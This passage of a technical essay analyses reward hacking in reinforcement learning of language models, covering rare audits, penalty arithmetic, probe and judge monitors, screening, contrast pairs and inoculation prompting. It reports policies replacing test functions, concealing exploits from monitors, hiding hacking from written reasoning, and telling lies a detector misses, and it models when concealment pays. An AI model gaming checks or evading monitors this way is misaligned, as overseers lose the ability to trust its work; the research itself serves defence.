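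Excessive abstention is not inevitable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers across several models. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe requires a training mixture in which answering everything loses reward on average. When audits are rare, attempts will often still gain reward on average, because most exploits earn full reward. The risk of excessive abstention is greatest on hard tasks, where honest success is unlikely and exploits are common. On these tasks, a penalty strong enough to make exploits worse than failures can make giving up the best option, at least until the policy stops exploiting.

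### Whether the policy blames the intent first

The feature count at the start treats all explanations as equally easy to learn. Pretraining data includes many descriptions of cheating, so a pretrained model may already represent "gaming the check" as a single concept that affects many of its actions. One update could then change this concept more than it changes any link between dates and failure.

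Suppose the concept has the same weight as 100 surface features. After one catch, it shares the blame with about 100 of them and receives half. After two catches, it shares the blame with 10 and receives 91%, and after three it receives 99%. Nobody has measured the real weight, but if it is this large, a few catches might be enough.

Some evidence supports broad learning of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of data that rewards beneficial behavior to a realistic training run. According to OpenAI, the model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception. It improved in new domains even when the beneficial data came from only one domain. But this training rewarded the intended trait directly and repeatedly, whereas a policy penalized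 on one trajectory would have to learn the trait indirectly from a single example.

A model can also represent the right distinction without acting on it. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B could name, in a separate chat and with a probability above 90%, the word that had been accidentally inserted into the request. The word still raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position.

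The policy may also attribute the penalty to a different concept from the one the developer has in mind. OpenAI researchers took several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training, and taught copies of each that the grader preferred one coding style and an opposing authority preferred another. Copies of later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often. A model with a strong concept of what its grader prefers could attribute a penalty to that concept, and learn what the audit detects instead of why the developer objects to the exploit. To distinguish these outcomes, a test has to vary the exploit, its surface features and the presence of an audit separately.

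## Continued gaming that the auditor no longer sees

An audit can only penalize the exploits it detects, so a policy can lower its penalties either by exploiting less or by switching to exploits that the audit detects less often. The audit results may look the same in both cases. Suppose 20% of attempts contain an exploit and the audit detects 90% of those exploits. If the policy switches to a variant that the audit detects only 20% of the time, the share of audited attempts with a recorded exploit falls from 18% to 4%, even though the policy exploits as often as before.

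### When concealment pays

Let a pass earn 1 and a failure 0. Honest attempts pass with probability $h$, and open exploits always pass. Let $F$ be the probability of an audit times the reward that an exploit loses when caught. The audit recognizes open exploits with probability $d_o$ and concealed ones with probability $d_c$. Concealment has a cost $k$, for example because the disguised version passes less often. The expected rewards are

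$$R_{\text{honest}} = h, \qquad R_{\text{open}} = 1-d_oF, \qquad R_{\text{concealed}} = 1-k-d_cF.$$

Concealed exploits earn more than open ones once $F$ exceeds $k/(d_o-d_c)$, and more than honest work until $F$ reaches $(1-k-h)/d_c$. Between these two values, concealment pays best. For $h=0.5$, $k=0.1$, $d_o=0.9$ and $d_c=0.2$, the rewards are:

| Expected fine $F$ | Honest work | Open exploit | Concealed exploit |
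|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −1.70 | 0.30 |

An expected penalty of 0.56 is enough to deter open exploits, but concealed exploits remain advantageous until it reaches 2. In the date-parsing example, a reward of −1 for a caught exploit is a loss of 2, so an expected penalty of 2 would require auditing every attempt. A reward of −10 on 2% of attempts gives an expected penalty of only 0.22. Group normalization also limits how much a larger penalty can help.

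False alarms raise the fine needed to deter concealment. If the audit wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$, honest work earns $h-fF$ on average, and concealment earns more until $F$ reaches $(1-k-h)/(d_c-f)$. With $f=0.05$, the required fine rises from 2 to 2.67. If the audit flags concealed exploits no more often than honest work, no fine can make honest work the better choice.

Training reinforces the variants that the policy produces rather than comparing these averages directly, so a policy that never produces a concealed exploit can't learn to prefer one.

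### Monitors on every output

Wong and colleagues studied evasion in 670 training runs, with ten random seeds per experiment. Besides the programming environment, they built two others in which Qwen3-4B learned an exploit without prompting or fine-tuning toward it:

| Environment | What earns reward | The exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.5 for code that compiles, 3.0 more for passing the tests | Replacing the test function |
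| Medical chat | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Confirming the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biographies | The number of facts, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing, with double weight on the number | Inventing facts |

They then added a *monitor*, a detector that checks every output during training. One kind was an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. For the programming environment, they trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. The other kind was a language model, Qwen3 235B, that judged each answer using a general description of reward hacking. Its prompt described how the environment graded answers but did not mention the environment's flaw. An answer that the monitor flagged lost 3.0 in reward, as much as a pass gained.

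These monitors check everything, unlike rare audits, so the experiments show what happens when the frequency of checks is not the problem. In the programming environment, most runs still ended with the exploit. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems honestly than the original model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than policies trained without the loophole.

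The policy evaded the probe in two stages. At first it produced exploits that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, after exploits had become common, the policy's internal activations also changed, so that the probe scored text lower than it would have scored the same text in the original model. This second change could make other tools that read the activations less reliable. It occurred even though the policy received only an ordinary penalty, with no gradient from the probe. The shift was mostly confined to the monitored layer and a nearby one.

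Learning to evade one judge also helped the policy evade others. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who keeps a second judge out of training to check the first therefore can't assume that their errors are independent.

### Random errors and systematic errors

To separate a monitor's accuracy from its vulnerability to evasion, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors. They took the true labels and flipped some at random, so that the monitor was right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. Its errors followed no pattern, and the policy had nothing to learn from them. The simulated monitors at 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both in suppressing exploits and in preserving honest performance.

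For the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues give expected rewards of 0.8 for an exploit and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. An exploit earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times out of ten:

$$3.5-0.9\times 3.0 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and draws a false alarm 10% of the time:

$$0.5+0.35\times 3.0-0.1\times 3.0 = 1.25.$$

The comparison has a simple general form. If the penalty is $w$ times the reward for a pass, the monitor flags a share $d$ of exploits and a share $f$ of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability $h$, then honest work earns more when

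$$w\,(d-f) > 1-h.$$

With $w=1$ and $h=0.35$, the difference between the two flag rates must exceed 65 percentage points. The table applies this condition to the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training:

| Monitor | Exploits flagged | Other answers flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 |
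| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 41 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 64 |
| GLM 5.1 as judge | 67.0% | 4.2% | 63 |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87.1% | 4.7% | 82 |

Under the standard probe, exploits earned more reward than honest attempts from the start, so the policy had no need to evade the probe. Under the Qwen3 judge, the two earned almost exactly the same, so a small loss of accuracy was enough to make exploits earn more. If evasion halved the judge's detection rate, an exploit would earn about 2.5 and an honest attempt about 1.45.

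The simulated 70% monitor did at least as well as the standard probe and the Qwen3 judge, even though its difference was about the same as the probe's and much smaller than the judge's. The arithmetic doesn't explain this, because it treats the detection rate as fixed. The simulated monitor, which flags exploits at random, still caught 70% of them at the end of training, whereas the probe and the judge caught fewer as the policy changed.

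Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to which monitor will stay reliable during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had nearly identical flag rates before training, but afterward policies monitored by GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse. Similarly, in *HACKTRACE* (2026), longer training ended with 0.0% cheating under one penalty and 50.9% under another that used the same labels.

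The condition also implies that easier problems could help without involving the monitor, because they raise $h$ and so lower the required difference. Wong and colleagues found that all ten unmonitored runs exploited the grader on their standard problems, which the original model solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, only 60% of runs did, and the exploit appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps changed little.

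### Stronger penalties

Wong and colleagues then varied the monitor's influence. They set the penalty to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a pass, changed the threshold for a flag, and tried penalties proportional to the monitor's score. To compare these designs, they measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps.

Penalties that made up a larger share of the reward suppressed exploits more (a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that exploited). With probes, they also correlated with larger shifts in the policy's activations, though more weakly, at −0.24. Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce exploits. The policy learned the exploit without first evading these penalties, and incurred one occasionally. The condition predicts this for $w=0.5$, where the required difference is 130 points and even a perfect monitor reaches only 100.

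A rare audit is likely to fail to deter open exploits before concealment becomes a concern, because open exploits earn the most reward when the expected penalty is very small. Concealment becomes more attractive as the developer audits more often or finds a way around the limits on large penalties. A drop in caught exploits after either change could therefore mean that the policy is gaming less or that it is hiding more of its gaming.

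The strongest penalties could also destroy useful behavior. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning that almost all of the policy's answers were wrong. When the monitor penalized most of a group, a meaningless answer that it did not flag scored higher than a serious attempt that failed and was flagged, so GRPO reinforced the meaningless answer. In the example that Wong and colleagues examined, nearly all the flags were false alarms. Only 12 of the 670 runs degenerated, two of them from a different cause.

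### Screening instead of penalizing

*Screening* drops a flagged output from training. Wong and colleagues removed it before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, and it contributed nothing to the policy gradient. The date-parsing group shows how this differs from a penalty. Suppose that one of the three other passes is a concealed exploit:

| Treatment of the caught exploit | Its advantage | Concealed exploit | Each honest pass | Each failure |
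|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.94 | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| Reward of −1 | −1.77 | +1.06 | +1.06 | −0.35 |
| Screening | None | +1.07 | +1.07 | −0.80 |

The concealed exploit's advantage is 2.83 higher than the caught one's under the penalty and 1.07 higher under screening, where the caught exploit has no effect. Screening therefore puts less pressure on the policy to change what the monitor detects, and it keeps more of the contrast between passes and failures. But it doesn't push the policy away from the caught exploit, and it reinforces the concealed one as much as the penalty does.

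Wong and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. When they screened outputs with probes, the policy's activations did not shift to evade the probe, but exploits that the probe had missed from the start still spread. Screening with judges brought no benefit. Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs, because those labels did not count attempted exploits, which stayed in the training data.

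Screening has a more basic weakness when audits are rare. If the audit checks a fraction $p$ of exploits, screening removes only that fraction of their reinforcement. At 2%, the policy still receives about 98% of it, and repeating such audits never makes the average reinforcement negative. A rare audit therefore needs a penalty to have much effect, and screening is better suited to a monitor that can check nearly every output.

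In the remaining two environments, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a lower threshold and easier problems for probes. For judges, they kept the penalty but used a more capable model. In medical chat, both approaches reduced exploits to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the biography environment, the improved judge also suppressed the exploit, but the improved probe reduced it only slightly. That probe had caught 68% of the exploits in a test set but caught only about 30% of those that appeared as the exploit spread during training.

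A probe trained on the exact exploit works better. Wong and colleagues trained one on outputs from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to replace the test function. The probe suppressed the exploit when they repeated those runs and also in seven new ones. The activations did not shift in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they shifted about as much as under the general probe, so the policy had begun to evade the monitor even where exploits were suppressed.

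### Exploits that disappear from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can reveal an exploit that is hard to recognize in the result. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. It also found that penalizing the reasoning could lead the policy to hide its intent while it continued to game the reward.

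A later example is a small Google training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. Judging by the figures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, openness changed much less than the change in wording suggested.

Suppose that the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were then 126 at the end, and the share that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%:

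| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about a tenth, while unmentioned hacks quadrupled. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% decline.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the increase in hacking, since hacking often grows during training anyway.

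Developers can train against a policy's reasoning without intending to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases at another company. An auditor can have the same effect by penalizing exploits it finds by reading the reasoning. If two trajectories contain the same exploit and the auditor recognizes it only in the one whose reasoning mentions it, the penalty discourages the mention along with the exploit. A penalty based only on the files and test results would not depend on what the policy wrote in its reasoning, and the auditor could still use the reasoning to find exploits for study.

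### When training with a lie detector produces honesty

A developer with few expensive labels may want to train a detector on them and use it to check everything. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a version of this idea. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts facts in the prompt. They used the true labels of 5% of these to train a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In the remaining examples, a truthful answer received a reward of +1, an undetected lie +2 and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on preferences based on these values, and trained the policy with either GRPO or DPO.

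If the detector catches a share $d$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is $2(1-d)-d = 2-3d$. Lying should therefore earn less than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. In the experiments, GRPO policies lied in over 85% of their answers even when the detector had caught nearly 70% of the lies in the dataset. The policies had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, so $d$ was close to zero for the lies they told.

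Three changes made honesty more likely. One was a more sensitive detector. A GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, but in only 8% with one that caught 95%. The other two changes were a stronger penalty on the distance from a reference policy and a switch to DPO:

| Training | Lies caught by the detector in the dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
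| GRPO, weak distance penalty | About 70% | About 90% undetected lies |
| GRPO, strong distance penalty | About 70% | Lies approach zero |
| GRPO, varying distance penalty | About 90% | Mostly honest, with a much weaker effect of the penalty |
| DPO | Realistic detection rates | Under 25% lies |

Both changes limit how much the policy can explore. With GRPO, the policy tries several answers to each question and learns directly which ones earn the most reward, whereas with DPO it gets only one pair of answers per question and has little opportunity to discover which lies escape detection.

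The policy's honesty at high detection rates is less secure than it looks, because an undetected lie still received twice the reward of the truth. According to Cundy and Gleave, the policy remained honest because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to reward them highly. When they used a more powerful reward model, policies generally lied more at the same detection rate. A larger reward model might also learn the pattern from fewer examples. An audited policy could likewise be honest only because it has not yet produced a concealed exploit that increases its reward.

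Nearly all answers from one deceptive policy scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught those answers, but it would also have raised more false alarms. This pattern resembles the bunching below an audit threshold that Wang and colleagues looked for. It is a reason to examine the full distribution of scores, not only the number of flags.

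### Auditing correctness

If an audit looks for suspicious signs, such as a strange edit or an admission in the reasoning, the policy has many ways to change those signs and keep the reward. It has fewer if the audit checks whether the task was done correctly. If the date parser fails a protected copy of the tests, it fails the audit regardless of how the policy presented its work.

In the earlier example, a perfect test of correctness has $d_o=d_c=1$, so concealing an exploit lowers its reward without making it less likely to be caught. If a caught exploit receives a reward of −1, auditing a third of attempts lowers the expected reward of any exploit by 0.67. This leaves 0.33 for an open exploit and 0.23 for a concealed one, compared with 0.50 for honest work. A detector that recognizes only 20% of concealed exploits would have to check every attempt to reduce the expected reward of a concealed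 exploit to that of honest work. A correctness audit can therefore be worth paying for even when it costs several times as much as a detector.

Results from the same programming environment are consistent with this. Monitoring every answer mostly failed, whereas Li and colleagues cut exploits to at most 0.2% by auditing the correctness of a third of the passing answers, chosen by the fewest-passes rule. The comparison is imperfect because their runs lasted 40 steps instead of 400 and used a different penalty.

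Correctness audits can miss exploits too, because hidden tests may be incomplete and an exploit may happen to pass them. An honest solution can also fail the hidden tests because of a bug that the visible tests missed, and it would then receive the reflected penalty as if it were an exploit. If this happened to 5% of honest attempts, the average reward for honest work in the example would fall from 0.50 to 0.47, which is still more than either kind of exploit earns.

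A correctness audit can still miss concealed exploits if a detector of suspicious signs selects the outputs to audit. Any exploit the detector doesn't select escapes, however good the audit is, so the detection rate $d_c$ is at most the share of concealed exploits that the detector selects. Random audits, or audits of the groups with the fewest passes, don't depend on how suspicious an individual output looks.

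## Making the intended lesson the one that is learned

An audit of correctness leaves few ways to hide an exploit, but it still gives a single verdict on a whole attempt, which has hundreds of features. The developer can influence which of these features the policy learns to avoid, because the other outputs in the update, the definition of an exploit, the reward for proper work and the wording of the prompt all affect which one best explains the penalty.

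### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair puts the caught output next to one that differs from it in as few ways as possible. In the simplest case, every feature has its own parameter, and an update pushes a feature by the sum of the advantages of the outputs that contain it. With an advantage of −1 for an exploit and +1 for an honest pass, the date-parsing attempt gives:

| Outputs in the update | Push on replacing the test function | Push on dates | Push on long comments |
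|---|---|---|---|
| The caught attempt alone | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The caught attempt and an honest date task with few comments | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The caught attempt and an honest date task with long comments | −1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary GRPO group is closest to the second row, because its answers share a topic but not a style. The honest attempt with long comments clears both.

That pair still leaves combinations. The network may have a feature for replacing the test function in heavily commented date code, and this feature gets the same −1 as the exploit itself. Adding the same exploit in a short sorting task with few comments, next to an honest solution of that task, raises the push on the exploit to −2 and leaves the combination at −1. A different exploit broadens the lesson further. The table shows which explanations fit each added output:

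| Explanation of the penalty | Honest date task, long comments, 40 turns, adds test cases: rewarded | Short sorting task, replaces the test function: penalized | Short sorting task, hard-codes the expected answers: penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, long comments or a lot of activity | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Any edit to a test file | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Replacing the test function in commented date code | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
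| Replacing the test function anywhere | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Gaming the check | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Gaming the check in a way this audit detects | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A pair whose labels all come from the same audit cannot distinguish the last two rows, because that audit detected every exploit it penalized. The developer needs a stronger check that occasionally finds an exploit the ordinary audit missed.

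Soubki and colleagues simulated the underlying problem. In their simulation, a hidden quality alone determines an action's chance of reward, and one parameter sets how strongly an irrelevant trait correlates with that quality. Contrast pairs weaken this correlation in the training data.

The caught attempt is itself a good source of pairs. If the developer saved the state after turn 30, the policy can continue from there until it produces an honest pass. The two attempts then share their first 30 turns word for word. If their advantages are equal and opposite, the gradients from those turns cancel exactly in the first optimizer step.

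This requires a moderate amount of extra work. Suppose the policy exploits in 40% of continuations and passes honestly in 30%. Finding an honest pass then takes an average of 3.3 continuations of ten turns each, which is less text than one complete attempt. Since 70% of continuations pass the initial check and need an audit, the search adds about 2.3 audits per caught exploit.

Another language model could write the missing half of a pair, but its style would then be a surface feature that distinguishes the two halves. Having it write both halves would remove that difference, but the update would then penalize text that the policy was unlikely to produce, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest. It is safer to penalize only exploits that the policy wrote and to use the other model's text, if at all, as the rewarded half.

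The closest evidence comes from related problems. In the refusal experiments by Xue and colleagues, 248 matched harmless examples prevented more overrefusal than about 22,000 general ones. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to investigate other models for planted misbehavior. When the reward scored each investigation alone, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, but the false-positive rate stayed low only when training also included targets with nothing to find. In the best configuration, these targets made up half of each batch, which would take a lot of compute if every example required a long trajectory.

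### Labeling attempts instead of successes

Sometimes an agent tampers with a test and fails anyway. An audit of only passing answers misses this tampering, so the attempt is treated as an ordinary failure even though the agent did what the penalty is meant to discourage.

Suppose one of the four failures in the date-parsing group also replaced the test function, but its version crashed. If the caught exploit scores −1, the failed attempt has an advantage of −0.35, the same as an honest failure. If the caught exploit scores −10, the failed attempt has an advantage of +0.24, so the update reinforces an attempted exploit. Scoring both the caught exploit and the failed attempt −1 gives each an advantage of −1.35 and the honest failures −0.15.

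*HACKTRACE* tested how the choice of label affects a detector. The dataset contains 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing code and running tests. One set of labels marked any shortcut visible in the final files, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. The other marked a shortcut only if the attempt passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Among the test problems with editable tests, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut, but only 333 of these met the second criterion.

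The researchers measured how often a detector rated an attempted shortcut as more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 50% is chance. Three versions of their detector reached 96% to 99.8% after training on attempts. After training on successes, they reached 13% to 65%, and two of them usually rated the honest attempt as more suspicious. The gap was much smaller when the agent could not edit the tests.

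They then subtracted the detector's score, between 0 and 1, from the reward during GRPO training. A pass earned 1 and a failure 0, and a weight set the size of the penalty. In one training setup, evaluated on new problems, the results were:

| Penalty weight | Reward for a passing exploit with the highest score | Exploits, share of passing answers | Honest passes, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
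| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A weight of 2 gives a passing exploit a reward of −1, which equals the reflected penalty. In a second setup, this weight reduced exploits to 2.4% of passing answers, while a weight of 10 reduced them to 4.7%. With another version of the detector, the rate was 3.0% at a weight of 2 and 1.5% at a weight of 10. Raising the penalty far above the reflected one therefore brought no consistent gain.

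All these penalties used attempt labels, so the experiments show that such labels make a better detector, but not how much they improve the policy. The prompt also told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so some of the original cheating was obedience. Under the stronger penalties, 27% to 32% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly, but only 16% to 17% also passed the hidden ones, so honest passes were often wrong.

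One of the penalties taught the policy almost the same wrong lesson as in the date-parsing example. The penalty used a detector that classified answers by their words, and the policy learned to leave out the comments while keeping the exploit. By step 240, exploits again made up 46% of passing answers in training, now mostly without comments, and the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. A detector based on generation states, not used in that run's reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. Including comment-free exploits in the word-based detector's training data might have delayed this failure, though the policy could have found other words to change.

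### Credit for the proper way of working

A penalty makes one action less likely, but the policy's existing tendencies determine what replaces it. *RLVP* also rewards the replacement. It is meant for rules that don't determine whether the task succeeds, such as reading a file before overwriting it. A simple program checks every action, penalizing the tokens of those that break a rule and giving a small reward to the tokens of those that fulfill one. The method normalizes these signals separately from the outcome reward, so neither makes the other negligible.

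The experiment that isolated the penalty trained Qwen3-30B on formal mathematical proofs and penalized each step that caused an error. When the penalty was the only reward, all three runs fell into the inaction trap, because a policy that attempts no steps makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress led to perfect success in one run, but the other two still collapsed. Three signals that did not include a penalty worked in every run.

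The method that avoided inaction keeps the outcome reward as the main incentive and gives the policy credit for compliance as well as penalizing violations. Training starts with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant work and phases out the penalty and credit once the policy complies reliably. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, this method produced high success with almost no violations, while the penalty without the credit and demonstrations gave inconsistent results. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the policy had not become passive. The success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for training on outcomes alone, a difference within the noise.

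For the date-parsing agent, the developer could give a small credit for running the original tests after editing the parser. The developer can easily check this on every attempt, so the credit provides a steady signal between rare audits. It also works in groups where all eight attempts fail and the outcome reward produces no update.

But the policy can earn credit without doing the task. When *RLVP*'s method rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for running tests and making edits in software repair, test runs rose to 7.6 per attempt in one training run and 12.9 in the other, but the model still solved almost nothing. Ten test runs at a credit of 0.1 each would earn as much as a pass, so the developer should give that credit at most once per attempt.

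The rules also have to fit the task. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting led the policy to stop taking the risky actions that the job required. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. They could be used to check whether a change was permitted, but not whether it was the one the customer wanted.

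### Penalties that change as the exploits change

A fixed list of exploits goes out of date as the policy learns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that updates the list during training. Every five steps, a large language model reviews 32 outputs from the previous batch, with their reward-model scores, for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favor. It then adds at most one new penalty, written as a short description. A smaller model checks every training output against all active descriptions, and each match lowers the output's reward by 0.5. A penalty expires when none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

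In this different use of a rare audit, the large model reads only 1.25% of the 512 outputs per step, but what it finds affects the reward of all later outputs. The cheaper judge makes this possible, but the policy can then use what that judge misses to conceal its behavior.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. They measured quality with outside benchmarks that were not part of the reward:

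| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policy also learned a narrow lesson from each penalty. With the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, it grew in the same way, despite earlier penalties on other formulaic habits, until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end, so their penalties had to stay active.

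Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. After retraining on these pairs and the original 30,000 examples, the reward model was about as accurate as before on its test set. The policy exploited it again, and most of the new exploits differed from the old ones.

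This is a warning about contrast pairs but not a clean test of them, because the pairs were used to correct a reward model rather than a policy, and the two replies in each pair shared only a prompt. The preferred reply could therefore differ from the rejected one in length, tone or anything else the old reward model liked. Even carefully matched pairs contain only exploits that someone has already found.

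### Stating the reason

A written critique carries more information than a numerical penalty. After an audit, the developer could write that the agent replaced the test function, that the task was to repair the parser, and that the same objection applies to hard-coded answers. The developer then needs a way to turn this critique into a change in behavior.

Dynalize gives the text to a judge, so the policy receives only the judge's score. Cursor's hints act on the policy more directly. A critique of the caught exploit could serve as a hint, provided the policy behaves differently after reading it.

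In one *RLVP* experiment, the agent could change a protected file only after reading an access-control file and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The base model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Training with rewards therefore had no correct attempt to reinforce, and success stayed at zero. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on every new instance. An example may therefore help more than an explanation when a policy never works honestly in some situation.

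Habits from earlier training can also weaken the effect of instructions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of the requests with the prompt, down from 100% without it. The original model accepted none with the same prompt.

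*RLVP* found that a policy's criticism of its own work made a worse penalty than a fixed rule in a customer-service task, although such criticism would be an easy source of explanations. The critic, a copy of the policy, flagged every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. Training with its penalty left 0.94 violations per attempt and no successful attempts, whereas training with the rule reduced violations to 0.38 and raised success to 33%. A critic that was frozen during training did equally badly, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the roughly 6% of flags that were false. The comparison used a small model and three runs with large variation, and the penalty was not paired with a credit for compliance.

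None of these experiments compares an explained penalty with an unexplained one on exploits that the explanation didn't mention. They support using critiques to write rules, hints or demonstrations, but they don't establish that explaining a penalty teaches the policy a broader lesson.

### Changing what the prompt says about the exploit

Uncaught exploits keep earning reward between audits. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what the policy learns from them. During training, the developer explicitly permits the exploit in the prompt, for example by writing that any way of passing the tests is acceptable. Because the exploit is allowed, the policy can learn it without changing how it treats ordinary instructions. The developer then removes the permission for deployment.

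A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the log-odds of exploiting are the sum of a part shared by all prompts and a part specific to the current prompt, and that training changes both equally. The policy initially exploits 10% of the time under a neutral prompt and 90% under the permissive one. Training under the neutral prompt until the rate reaches 99% raises the log-odds there by 6.8. Reaching 99% under the permissive prompt takes an increase of only 2.4. Half of that increase is in the shared part, so the rate under the neutral prompt rises from 10% to only 27%.

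The protection is incomplete even in this model, and it depends on how much of the learned change carries over from one prompt to another. In reinforcement learning with the replaceable test function, some runs ended with few exploits under the ordinary prompt, while in others the policy learned the exploit almost completely. The permissive prompt that protected best also reduced accuracy the most.

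A disadvantage of a permissive prompt is that the policy produces more exploits to train on. In *Recontextualization*, the policy writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the exploit, and the update then treats them as responses to a prompt that permits it. In the model above, if advantages are measured against the mean, the push toward exploiting is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the exploit rate among the sampled answers. This is about 0.02 when $p$ is 2% and 0.09 when $p$ is 90%.

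The drawback is that the policy no longer trains on text it produced under the same prompt. If the implementation divides each token's probability under the new prompt by its probability under the old one, the ratios differ from 1 before any update, so clipping can remove gradients as early as the first step.

These methods are awkward to combine with a penalty. If the prompt permits any way of passing and the agent then loses reward for replacing the test function, the penalty contradicts the prompt, and dates or comments explain the penalty better by comparison. With recontextualization, the developer can choose the prompt after the audit. The developer could keep an ordinary prompt that asks for a real solution for all audited answers, honest and dishonest, and use the permissive prompt only for unaudited ones. The experiments described here don't test this split.

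Gradient routing applies a similar idea to parameters. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) confines the updates from detected exploits to an adapter, a small set of added parameters that is removed after training. In the experiments, this could prevent even exploits the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task. Unlike a penalty, gradient routing doesn't reward the policy for evading the monitor. However, the experiments used small models and simple monitors, and an audit that rarely catches anything would supply few updates to confine.

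### Other exploits and other prompts

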